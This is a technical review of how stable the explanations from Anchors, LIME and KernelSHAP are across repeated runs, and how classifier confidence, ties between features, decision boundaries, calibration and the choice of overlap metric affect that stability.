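The twelve-way tie at $t=0.5$ has two causes. Seven of the words have no effect on the label. They pass the lenient threshold only because the label stays the same under random deletion 97% of the time, and a tolerance of 0.03 would exclude them all. The other five would remain even at zero tolerance, because the text repeats the same evidence several times and any one of these words is enough to guarantee the label.

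*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal removal set. The five weighted words belong to both kinds of set, and the seven others to neither. An anchor of one weighted word is therefore true but incomplete, while an anchor of one unweighted word gives no information about what the classifier used. Their reported precisions, 1 and about 0.97, hardly distinguish them.

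Redundancy is common in reviews because people often give several reasons for the same opinion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing" are both genuine minimal sufficient sets for one prediction. It contrasts them with sets that qualify only because other words were deleted. For instance, in another text, either of two occurrences of "amazing" qualifies, although the model's decision doesn't depend on the second.

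Explanations can tie in this way even when the label is certain. La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, compute sets of words that provably keep a neural network's prediction the same under any replacement of the other words within fixed bounds. They report that anchors often lack this guarantee. But when all words are weighted equally, their definition requires only that the explanation be one of the smallest such sets, so which one the reader sees is still arbitrary.

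*What made you do this?* (2018) returns a collection of sufficient sets with no words in common, chosen so that masking all of them together changes the decision. For the twelve-word text at $t=0.5$, the collection could include each of the five weighted words as its own set. But the method can miss alternatives that overlap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* points out that once it has used "Tastes" with "good", it can't also return "Tastes" with "refreshing". The method also returns nothing if the classifier would reach the same decision for an average input, on the grounds that it is hard to say which part of the input is responsible for what is in effect a default.

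Anchors can't make these distinctions, partly because its test discards the scores. At $t=0.5$, the original text has a confidence of 0.95, which drops to 0.71 if only the weight-5 word remains and to 0.52 if only the weight-1 word remains. The label is positive in all three cases. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measured this loss for boosted decision trees and found that strictly sufficient sets often guarantee much less confidence than the original prediction had. The paper proposes requiring a minimum confidence as well as the right label, which lengthened the explanations only modestly. In the twelve-word text, a minimum of 0.75 would rule out all one-word explanations, but six pairs of words would meet it, leaving a smaller tie.

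### Anchors that contain ignored words

*A Sea of Words* claims in Proposition 4 that exhaustive Anchors never includes a word the classifier ignores, but the proof doesn't cover one-word anchors, which confident predictions tend to produce. The proof drops the ignored word to get a shorter anchor, but dropping the only word of a one-word anchor leaves the empty set, which doesn't count as an anchor. At $t=0.5$ the conclusion still holds, because the final choice by precision leaves only weighted words. But if a classifier labels every text positive, every one-word anchor has a precision of 1, and the procedure has to return an ignored word.

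The default implementation of Anchors sometimes returns words that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues built a logistic classifier with a coefficient of zero for the word "indie" and ran Anchors 100 times on one review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They consider this misleading for the user, even though it was infrequent, and say that other examples are easy to construct.

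They suspect that the approximate search is entirely responsible. That may be true of this example, but they also state that Proposition 4 fails for empirical Anchors, which checks every set. Suppose "great" has a true precision of 0.945 and adding "indie" doesn't change it. The pair's precision is estimated from its own random samples, so the estimate may be 0.955. The pair then passes, and "indie" appears in the anchor because of a sampling error of one percentage point.

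## What do the experiments on Anchors and confidence show?

The evidence that confidence makes anchors arbitrary comes mainly from two experiments by Lopardo and colleagues, one on logistic classifiers and one on neural networks. In both, they ran Anchors ten times with default settings on each review the classifier labelled positive, and checked whether the anchors contained the words that should matter most.

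For a logistic classifier, those words are the ones with the largest coefficient times inverse document frequency, by Proposition 7. Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, using Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each word, so they used the gradient instead, which measures how fast the network's output changes as a word's weight in the text changes. The logistic classifiers were right on 85–88% of test reviews, and the networks, with 3, 10 and 20 layers, were right on about 90%.

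The table shows the average scores. The reviews with confidence below 0.75 are a subset of those below 0.85, which are a subset of all the reviews.

| Classifier | Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| | Confidence below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3 layers | All | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
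| | Confidence below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers | All | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| | Confidence below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers | All | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| | Confidence below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| | Confidence below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

Agreement with the ranking mostly rises as confidence falls. The largest change is for the logistic classifier on Yelp, where agreement rises from 0.35 to 0.80. The 0.35 average includes the low-confidence reviews, so confident reviews alone must average less, and the difference between the two groups is larger than these figures show.

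On Yelp, the scores of two networks fall again at the lowest confidence, from 0.88 to 0.82 with 3 layers and from 0.78 to 0.69 with 10. Both still exceed the scores for all reviews. The twelve-word text showed that ties can return as confidence drops, so the scores need not rise steadily. But the paper doesn't give the number of reviews in each subset, and the dips may be noise. It also doesn't explain the empty cells, though presumably the 20-layer network classified too few reviews with such low confidence.

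### The explanation that Lopardo and colleagues give

They attribute the low scores to the software picking at random among many qualifying anchors. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) write more cautiously in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that several anchors "may" qualify when a prediction is easy. Neither paper counts the qualifying anchors for the reviews in the experiment, so this explanation is inferred from the scores.

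The table's comparison between classifiers doesn't support their claim that the networks are often extremely confident, which makes the choice of anchor more random and the similarity lower. On all reviews, the networks score higher than the logistic classifier in eight of nine comparisons, and on Yelp and IMDB the scores rise with the number of layers. These results don't refute the mechanism, because confidence isn't comparable between classifiers and the reference ranking differs too.

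"At random" can't mean that every word in the review is equally likely to be picked, either. Yelp reviews average 133 words, so a word picked that way would be the top-ranked one about 1% of the time, far below a score of 0.35. Perhaps a few words usually qualify, or some reviews have one clear anchor and others have dozens, but an average score doesn't show which.

### Agreement with a ranking versus agreement between runs

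The score compares each anchor with a ranking, not with the anchors from other runs. If Anchors returned the third-ranked word of a review in all ten runs, it would score 0 despite being perfectly stable. This could happen if the program examined tied words in a fixed order. For the networks, the ranking may also be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the full text, while Anchors deletes about half of it.

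High similarity scores give more information about stability than low ones, because two anchors that both resemble the same top words must resemble each other. Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, obeys the triangle inequality. If a review's anchors all have the same length, the distance between two of them is therefore at most the sum of their distances from the ranking. For Yelp reviews with confidence below 0.75, the logistic classifier's average distance from the ranking is 0.20, so the similarity between runs is at least 0.60 on average. For all Yelp reviews, the average distance is 0.65, which is too large for the inequality to give a bound. The experiment shows that anchors are fairly stable at low confidence, but leaves open whether they are unstable at high confidence.

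The spread of the scores comes closer to measuring stability. In their appendix, Lopardo and colleagues report that the 10-layer network's scores on Restaurants have a standard deviation of 0.39 overall and an average standard deviation of 0.17 across ten runs on the same review. The main results give ±0.2 for this experiment, so the published margins seem to describe variation between runs. If so, that variation falls from an average of 0.22 on all reviews to 0.15 on those with confidence below 0.75, across the ten combinations of classifier and dataset that have both figures.

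This is the direction the mechanism predicts, but the evidence is weak because the margins have only one decimal place and describe scores, not anchors. In the appendix experiment, the standard deviation is zero for half of the reviews, meaning that all ten runs got the same score. Usually this would mean the same anchor each time, but ten different one-word anchors that all leave out the top word would also get the same score.

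### What else differs between the reviews

Lopardo and colleagues selected low-confidence reviews rather than lowering the model's confidence on the same reviews. A review may get low confidence because it is short or because it mixes praise with complaints. Either would leave fewer words that could serve as an anchor on their own.

Less confident predictions also need longer anchors, and length affects the score. A one-word anchor can only score 0 or 1, but a three-word anchor can also score in between. Longer anchors also score higher by chance. In a review of 11 different words, one random word has an expected score of 0.09 against the top word, and three random words have an expected score of 0.18 against the top three. This could account for part of the modest rise on Restaurants, whose reviews average 11 words, but not for the rise on Yelp. In a smaller test on 50 restaurant reviews,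 Lopardo and colleagues replaced missing words with BERT's predictions instead of "UNK". The anchors became longer, and the 3-layer network's score was 0.83, compared with 0.68 in the main experiment.

The intercept shifts mentioned earlier come closest to manipulating confidence. Lopardo and colleagues applied them to four reviews, each with its own logistic classifier, and ran Anchors 100 times at each setting. They then repeated this with another type of linear classifier. The text and the word weights stayed fixed, so neither length nor content could explain a change. As the anchors grew, they gained words in the order of the ranking. The results show how often each of the top three words appeared, but not how much the runs overlapped.

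A direct test would combine the two designs by shifting the intercept for a few hundred reviews, running Anchors repeatedly with fresh seeds at each setting, and comparing the anchors with one another. It would also count how many sets of the shortest length pass the threshold, since the explanation depends on that number. Hwang and colleagues did part of this for SHAP. They compared pairs of runs, separating inputs with a predicted probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 from those between 0.4 and 0.6.

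### Document length and the comparison with LIME

Lopardo and Garreau had already compared Anchors with LIME on logistic classifiers in 2022, using the same three sources of reviews. Their index also measures the overlap between an explanation and the classifier's own top words. For a fair comparison, they took as many of LIME's highest-weighted words as the anchor contained.

LIME's index was 0.96 on Restaurants, 0.95 on Yelp and 0.94 on IMDB, while the index for Anchors was 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22. Anchors also took an average of 34 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 0.7 seconds for LIME. Lopardo and Garreau point out that a low index isn't necessarily an error, because a set of words can be sufficient for a prediction without containing the most important ones.

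On Yelp, the Anchors scores have an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.45, so nearly all the scores must be close to 0 or 1. One-word anchors would produce this pattern, and the theory predicts one-word anchors for confident classifiers.

The index for Anchors falls as reviews get longer. Yelp reviews are about twelve times as long as those in Restaurants, and IMDB reviews are probably longer still, since those in a different IMDB collection, used in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), average 395 words. Lopardo and colleagues say that longer documents make Anchors more unstable. But LIME's scores hardly change between datasets, so the top words aren't especially hard to find in a long review. Any harm from length must therefore come from how Anchors searches and from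 the fact that it accepts any set that passes.

Another result in Lopardo and colleagues' appendix supports this. They compared the default software with the version that checks every set, using the Restaurants and Yelp datasets. For two classifiers with simple rules, one that looks for a single word and a decision tree, the versions agreed completely on both datasets. For the logistic classifier, the overlap was 0.90 on Restaurants and 0.71 on Yelp. Long reviews lowered agreement only when many words contributed to the prediction.

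Length and confidence are hard to separate in such classifiers because longer reviews tend to have larger margins. Among predictions with confidence below 0.75, the logistic scores for Restaurants and Yelp are almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.80. This suggests confidence matters more than length, unless the low-confidence Yelp reviews are also short. The IMDB score is still lower, at 0.59. Comparing reviews of equal length at different confidences would help show which matters more.

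### How many words it takes to change a prediction

The explanation also assumes that confident predictions survive the removal of many words. Other researchers have tested this more directly, using two different measures. The first is how many words one can remove without changing the prediction, starting with the least important. The second is how many words one must remove to change it, starting with the most important. In the twelve-word text, these numbers are eleven and five at a confidence of 0.95, and nine and two at 0.75. The first number is large in both cases, so it is a weak indicator of confidence.

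In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word while the prediction stayed the same. They tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, and on average about two words remained. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model gave the same answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. The model still received the full paragraph, which may have supplied much of the answer.

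Feng and colleagues' search often found several remainders of the same minimum length for one input, much like tied anchors. They also trained the models further to be uncertain on these remainders. Accuracy barely changed, but the average remainder grew from 2.27 words to 4.97 on the paragraph task and from 1.50 to 2.20 on the sentence task. So lowering a model's confidence on fragments does increase the number of words needed for its prediction, though they didn't report whether ties became rarer.

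*Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) used a similar procedure on a network that turns word problems into equations. For half of the problems the network could solve, the procedure removed at least 68% of the words before the answer became wrong. It reduced one problem to "his number0 each his number1 many", and the network still produced the right equation with 99% confidence.

Serrano and Smith measured the second quantity in networks that use attention, a mechanism that weights each word or sentence before combining them. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually left the decision unchanged. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic, and this redundancy produces tied anchors. When they erased words or sentences in order of importance, the decisions of networks that process text in sequence often changed only after a large share had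 been erased.

Much of that resilience came from the architecture. A network that processes words in sequence mixes information from each word into its neighbours, so erasing one position doesn't fully erase the word. Networks without this step changed their decisions after far fewer erasures. In one of them, only 0.5% to 12.4% of Amazon reviews, depending on the order of erasure, had to lose more than half their words before the decision changed. That network is the closest to the word-counting classifiers in the Anchors experiments. But it had five classes instead of two, and a prediction can survive many more deletions when they are random, as in Anchors.

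The count also depends on how well the ranking finds the influential words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that adding task-specific information to the attention weights cut the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) removed on one medical dataset from 220 to 44. Deleting only one token avoids the problem of ordering, but it rarely has much effect. In *Double Trouble* (2021), it lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points on three tasks. But accuracy can hide changed labels, since a wrong answer that becomes right cancels out a right one that becomes wrong.

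None of these studies compares confident predictions with uncertain ones. The closest evidence comes from image classification. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) counts the separate regions of a photograph that are each enough to produce the predicted class. The program shrinks the photograph to a small region that preserves the class, sets that region aside and searches the rest, until what is left no longer gives the same class. It found six such regions in one photograph of a cat, including one around each ear. Over 50,000 images, the classifier was right 54% of the time when the program found one region, 81% when it found two, and 94% when it found ten or more. Easy images thus have more separate sufficient regions, as the explanation for Anchors requires. However, the study measured accuracy across groups of images, not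 the confidence of each prediction.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Anchors experiment on a large language model. One recent result is a reason not to assume that the findings would carry over, because it shows that an answer can depend on a single word even when it never varies between attempts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a question that a model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about 0%, again over 100 attempts.

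## Does high confidence also destabilise LIME and SHAP?

The argument about Anchors doesn't apply directly to LIME and SHAP, because they rank words by weight and have no threshold that many explanations could pass. With unlimited computation, each would return the same weights in every run, however confident the classifier was.

Words can still tie. In the toy sentence about very good food and service that is not bad, "not", "bad", "very" and "good" each have a SHAP value of exactly 0.25, and LIME also gives the four equal weights, as Lopardo and Garreau note for rules of this kind. An explanation that shows four words always shows these four, but if it shows only two, which of the six possible pairs appears depends on sampling noise. This tie is unrelated to confidence. In general, two words swap places between runs when the noise in their weights exceeds the gap between them, so confidence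 affects stability only by changing the noise or the gaps.

### How LIME samples a text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure. For a text with $d$ different words, LIME picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, each equally likely, and deletes $s$ of the words at random. It makes 5,000 such copies. A copy that has lost $s$ words gets the weight

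$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25 .$$

A copy with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters missing has 0.14. Because the weights fall slowly, copies missing more than half their words still account for about 18% of the total weight in a long text. The linear fit uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty has little effect with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words.

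Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the fitted weights approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their bound on the number of copies needed is far too pessimistic to use, because it contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, about $10^{69}$ at the default setting. In practice, the weights from 100 default runs on a Yelp review with 35 different words matched the predicted values well. Other methods adjust the number of copies to the input. *S-LIME* (2021) does this with a statistical test for whether the explanation is stable.

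### How SHAP samples a row of data

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, also fits a weighted linear model. Each sample is a "coalition", a set of features that keep their values from the explained input while the rest take values from a background row. The method can draw both the coalitions and the background rows at random.

Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows and at most 1,024 coalitions. With ten features or fewer, that covers every coalition, so only the choice of background rows varies between runs. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, so the sampled coalitions vary too. When they used the whole training set as background, disagreement between runs almost disappeared on a dataset with eight features. On a dataset with 16 features, the top three features for two neural networks still differed between runs in about 9–13% of comparisons.

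SHAP gives even more weight to heavily altered inputs than LIME does. When SHAP scores a feature, the case where no other feature is present counts as much as the case where all the others are.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran LIME and KernelSHAP on the same 120 people from a census dataset, using one random forest. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. However, KernelSHAP used many more model evaluations, with 1,500 coalitions each averaged over 40 background rows, against 5,000 samples for LIME. Patel didn't separate the results by confidence.

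### How a flat probability curve affects rankings

There is reason to expect LIME and SHAP to be less stable at high confidence. LIME usually explains a probability, as does SHAP in these studies, and the curve that converts a raw score into a probability is nearly flat at both ends. For a logistic classifier, the raw score is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the alternative's.

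Suppose a word adds 1 to the log-odds. If the full text has log-odds of 6, deleting the word lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9933, a drop of about 0.004. If the full text has log-odds of 0.5, the same deletion lowers it from 0.622 to 0.378, a drop of about 0.245. A second word that adds 0.8 lowers the probability by 0.003 in the first case and 0.197 in the second, so the gap between the two words is also smaller in the confident text, at about 0.001 compared with 0.048. An error of 0.002 could reverse their order in the confident text but not in the uncertain one.

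High confidence shrinks the gaps between LIME's weights, but it usually shrinks the error too. The weights are proportional to the variation in the probabilities LIME fits. If every probability moves ten times closer to 1, the weights, the gaps and the sampling noise all become ten times smaller, and the ranking is exactly as stable as before. Something close to this happens when the classifier stays very confident even on copies of the input with much of it removed. At high log-odds $z$, the distance of the probability from 1 is about $e^{-z}$, so adding 1 to the intercept divides every such distance by about 2.7, which makes the classifier more confident without making the ranking less stable.

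Sometimes the noise doesn't shrink in proportion to the gaps. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, for example, the rounding error doesn't shrink with confidence, and a difference of 0.004 can disappear. More commonly, some perturbed samples leave the flat region. Suppose a text has 60 different words, each adding 0.1 to the log-odds, with an intercept of 0. The full text has log-odds of 6, but a copy with half its words has 3, and a copy with a tenth of them has 0.6, where the curve is steep. LIME's weights reflect those copies as well as the ones near the original.

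To show the effect of confidence, the table compares this text with the same 60 words at an intercept of −5.5, where the model's prediction for the full text is 0.5. The values are large-sample approximations for LIME with 5,000 copies.

| | Log-odds of 6 | Log-odds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the probability curve at the full text | 0.0025 | 0.235 |
| LIME weight per unit of log-odds | 0.033 | 0.139 |
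| Standard error of the difference between two weights | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |
| Chance that a word worth 0.15 ranks below one worth 0.10 | 5% | 0.4% |

The slope at the full text is about 95 times smaller in the confident case, but LIME's weights are only about four times smaller. The noise shrinks less than the weights, by a factor of 2.6, so high confidence makes this ranking more fragile, though much less than you would expect from the effect of deleting a single word.

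The noise comes from the bend in the curve. If the probability were an exact linear function of which words are present, practically any large set of copies would give the same weights. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023), in *LIPEx*, make a related objection to LIME, that it fits an unbounded linear function to probabilities that can't go below 0 or above 1. They also found that LIME's chosen features were unstable when it used only a few copies close to the original. Their result doesn't show whether explanations of confident predictions were less stable than others.

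SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background rows, so high confidence alone doesn't make them small. If the average is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.998, the values sum to 0.498. The sum is small only when the average is close to the prediction, which is common when one class is rare.

Suppose 6.7% of borrowers default and the average prediction is also 0.067. The SHAP values of a borrower with a predicted risk of 0.02 sum to −0.047, while those of a borrower at 0.5 sum to 0.433. Both calculations use the same estimated average, so the noise from estimating it doesn't shrink with confidence. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 across borrowers, an average over 100 background rows has a standard error of 0.01, which is about a fifth of the first borrower's total and 2% of the second's.

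### Confident predictions in the SHAP study

Hwang and colleagues compared confident and uncertain predictions directly, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Share in the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 33.2% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 29.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 43.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 6.7% |

They trained five kinds of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. With each model fixed, they ran KernelSHAP five times per input, drawing a new random background each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They called predictions with probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 "certain" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "uncertain".

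Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions than for confident ones. But the rankings for confident predictions still differed by amounts that approached or exceeded the random baseline, which is the disagreement expected between rankings generated by a specified random process. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions could vary more than those of uncertain ones for several kinds of model.

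Hwang and colleagues suggest a "flat landscape" as the reason. When a prediction's SHAP values are small, neighbouring features in the ranking may have almost equal values, so a modest fluctuation is enough to swap them. As evidence, they show that several of the features whose values changed most between runs had small values on average. But these averages pool many inputs and several ways of choosing the background, so they don't measure the gaps within any one explanation, as the researchers acknowledge.

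Give Me Some Credit fits this account. It has by far the rarest positive class of the four datasets, so its average prediction should be close to that of a typical low-risk borrower. Hwang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't identify class imbalance as the cause. A better test would compare the gaps with the noise for each input, separately for certain and uncertain predictions. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) proposes suitable methods, which check whether an observed ranking is correct with high probability.

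The comparison is also limited to 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, because the standard network had no certain predictions on Diabetes. The two groups contain different people, who may differ in more than the model's confidence about them. The variation can't all be attributed to the background, because the seed didn't control which coalitions KernelSHAP drew.

Alice, the loan applicant from the same study, shows that the explanation of a confident prediction can be unstable even when its SHAP values aren't tiny. The model gave her a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the SHAP value for her credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and the value for her existing credits from 0.004 to 0.084. Coalition sampling probably contributes, because her dataset has 16 features and KernelSHAP samples only a small part of the possible coalitions. She is also an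 extreme case, since no feature ranked in her top three in four or more of the five runs, while the median applicant in that dataset had three features that did.

### The case for instability near the decision boundary

People more often expect the opposite, that explanations are least reliable where the classifier is undecided. Near the boundary between two classes, a small change to the input can change the predicted label, and the features that matter may change too.

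Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023), using a diabetes dataset with eight features and an artificial one with 100. They measured how much the ranking of features varied across repeated runs, both for an input and for the nearest point on the decision boundary. With LIME, the input's ranking varied less than the boundary point's in 94% of cases.

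They attribute the instability more to the shape of the boundary than to the input's distance from it. If two parts of the boundary are about equally close to the input but face in different directions, one run may sample more of the first part and another more of the second, which changes the weights. They therefore predicted that an input's explanation would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% farther away than the nearest. For LIME, this rule classified 96% of inputs correctly on the diabetes data and 97% on the artificial data. For KernelSHAP, the figures were 86% and 93%.

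These results are strong, but the rule is hard to interpret because a continuous boundary has points at every distance just beyond the nearest one. The "second-nearest" point therefore depends on how the search program samples the boundary. The KernelSHAP results on the artificial data may also be unreliable, because one of the paper's comparisons there has a standard deviation of about $10^{45}$, presumably from a numerical failure. And the rule doesn't imply that confident predictions have stable explanations, since an input far from the boundary can be almost equally distant from two parts of it.

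Some other work supports the near-boundary view but concerns different kinds of instability. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives a two-variable example in which LIME's weights are stable in the interior of a class but change near its edge. They change with the width of the neighbourhood that LIME uses, not between reruns with the same settings. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. The most important feature differs between the patients because the boundary near them is jagged. Their method estimates this uncertainty separately from the explainer's sampling noise, which they measure by rerunning the explainer on the same input. A jagged boundary can therefore make similar patients' explanations differ even when each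 explanation is the same on every run.

Far from the boundary, LIME has a different problem, which is that it may miss the part of the boundary that matters for the decision. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) attributes this to LIME sampling around the input without looking for the boundary. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) shows LIME following the overall shape of a curved boundary instead of its direction near the input. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, LIME at its default sampling width mostly picked features that mattered across the whole dataset. For one point, sampling ten times closer to it recovered the three features that mattered locally.

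These are failures of accuracy, and a method can repeat the same wrong explanation in every run, but they help explain why distance from the boundary is a poor guide to stability. The samples extend well beyond the input, so the noise depends on how the classifier behaves across that wider region.

### Calibrating a model before explaining it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ chosen on data held back from training. Like any rescaling of the raw score, this leaves the anchors the same but changes the LIME and SHAP values, because it changes the probabilities.

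Setting $T=2$ halves the log-odds from 6 to 3 and a word's contribution from 1 to 0.5. Deleting that word now lowers the probability by 0.028 instead of 0.004. In the confident 60-word text, the chance that LIME ranks the word worth 0.15 below the one worth 0.10 falls from 5% to less than 0.1%. This is because the gap between their weights grows, and the noise shrinks as the probabilities lie closer to a straight line. By this calculation, a classifier's overconfidence makes LIME's rankings less stable than they need to be.

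In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) calibrated several image classifiers and compared heat maps of the important pixels before and after. The maps changed most for methods that only query the model, and by the researchers' measures the new maps were more faithful and less noisy. The researchers did not test LIME or SHAP, partly because of the computation required.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner tested LIME and Shapley values on three image classifiers in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025). Calibration error tended to grow as they blanked out more of an image, so a correction fitted only to intact images isn't enough. They fitted a separate temperature for each of ten levels of blanking, which cut the largest calibration error by 85–96%. The resulting explanations better matched the regions that people consider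 important.

An explanation can agree with people and still vary between runs, and neither paper reports rerunning an explanation on the same image to see whether it changed less. Rerunning LIME on the same texts at several temperatures would isolate the effect of confidence better than comparing different inputs, because the predicted labels would stay the same.

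## How do repeated runs and overlap scores measure the randomness?

To measure run-to-run stability, researchers run the explanation method several times on the same trained model and input, each time with a new random seed. They score how similar the explanations are, repeat this for many inputs and average the scores.

The overlap score depends on what the seed controls. Alibi's text explainer would look perfectly stable if every run used its fixed default seed. The model also has to behave identically in every run. Hwang and colleagues could check this because SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction. These totals agreed to numerical precision across their five runs with different backgrounds, but the model could still have behaved differently on perturbed samples.

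Measures of robustness to small input changes can't replace reruns. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) divided the relative change in an explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. In a rerun all three changes are zero, so the ratio is meaningless. They also scored randomly assigned importance values, which shows what a method with no information about the model would get. Studies of reruns can use the same kind of baseline.

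### One reference run, all pairs or an average

To evaluate FRED, Lopardo and colleagues run an explanation method once, take its output as the reference, and rerun the method two or ten more times, depending on the experiment. Their robustness score is the average Jaccard similarity between the reference and the reruns.

Suppose four runs on one input return the sets {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b} and {d, e}. The first set has a similarity of 1/3 with the second, 1 with the third and 0 with the fourth, so the robustness score, which is the average of the three, is 0.44. If the last run had come first, the score would be 0. The average over all six pairs is 0.28 regardless of the order of the runs.

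The choice of reference matters less when researchers average over many inputs. In the example, the average over the four possible references is also 0.28, so the two approaches should give similar results for several hundred inputs. For a single input, the score still depends on the reference, even with extra reruns. If a method returns "great" in 80% of runs and "good" in the other 20%, two random runs agree 68% of the time, but the robustness score approaches 0.80 if the reference is "great" and 0.20 if it is "good".

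Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare each explanation with the average explanation instead of comparing every pair. With 100 runs, this takes 100 comparisons rather than 4,950. They average 90% of the runs, correlate each remaining run with that average, and rotate until every run has been compared, so that no run contributes to the average it is compared with. Their runs differ in the model's training seed, not the explainer's seed, but the arithmetic is the same.

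An average can hide distinct groups of runs, a possibility that Bogaert and colleagues leave for future work. In the toy sentence about very good food and service that is not bad, half the runs might highlight "not" and "bad" and the other half "very" and "good". The average would then give all four words equal weight, although no single run did.

### Measures for sets, rankings and weights

Jaccard similarity suits anchors, which are sets, and it also works for LIME and SHAP if one keeps only the top $k$ features. With $k = 3$, the score can only be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, and two runs that differ in a single feature score 0.5.

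Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, use a score that drops less when explanations differ. Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) divides the number of variables that two LIME explanations share by the number in each explanation, then averages the result over all pairs of runs. Replacing one variable out of three gives 0.67 instead of 0.5. They used ten runs, with seven variables in each explanation.

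Neither measure detects a change in order. Rank-biased overlap does, and it gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the top $\ell$ places of two rankings have in common. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use for $d$ features, the similarity is

$$\frac{A_1+pA_2+p^2A_3+\dots+p^{d-1}A_d}{d}+p^d ,\qquad p=1-\frac1d .$$

Because $p$ is less than 1, each additional place counts for less than the one before. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, has no such weighting. It is the share of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the effect of swapping two neighbouring features in a ranking of four.

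| Change | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Third and fourth swap | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Rank correlations also require both lists to contain the same features. If LIME shows six words out of a hundred and the six differ between runs, the researcher has to decide what rank to give a word that is missing from one of the lists.

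Hwang and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of their SHAP values. Jaccard similarity and rank-biased overlap therefore don't change when a feature's SHAP value goes from 0.05 to −0.05, even though its effect has reversed.

A distance between the weights does detect that reversal, but it can be small even when the top features change completely. Suppose six features have SHAP values of 0.052, 0.051, 0.050, 0.049, 0.048 and 0.047 in one run and the same values in reverse order in the next. The Euclidean distance between the runs (the square root of the summed squared differences) is only 0.008, while the values in each run sum to 0.297. But the two runs share none of their top three features.

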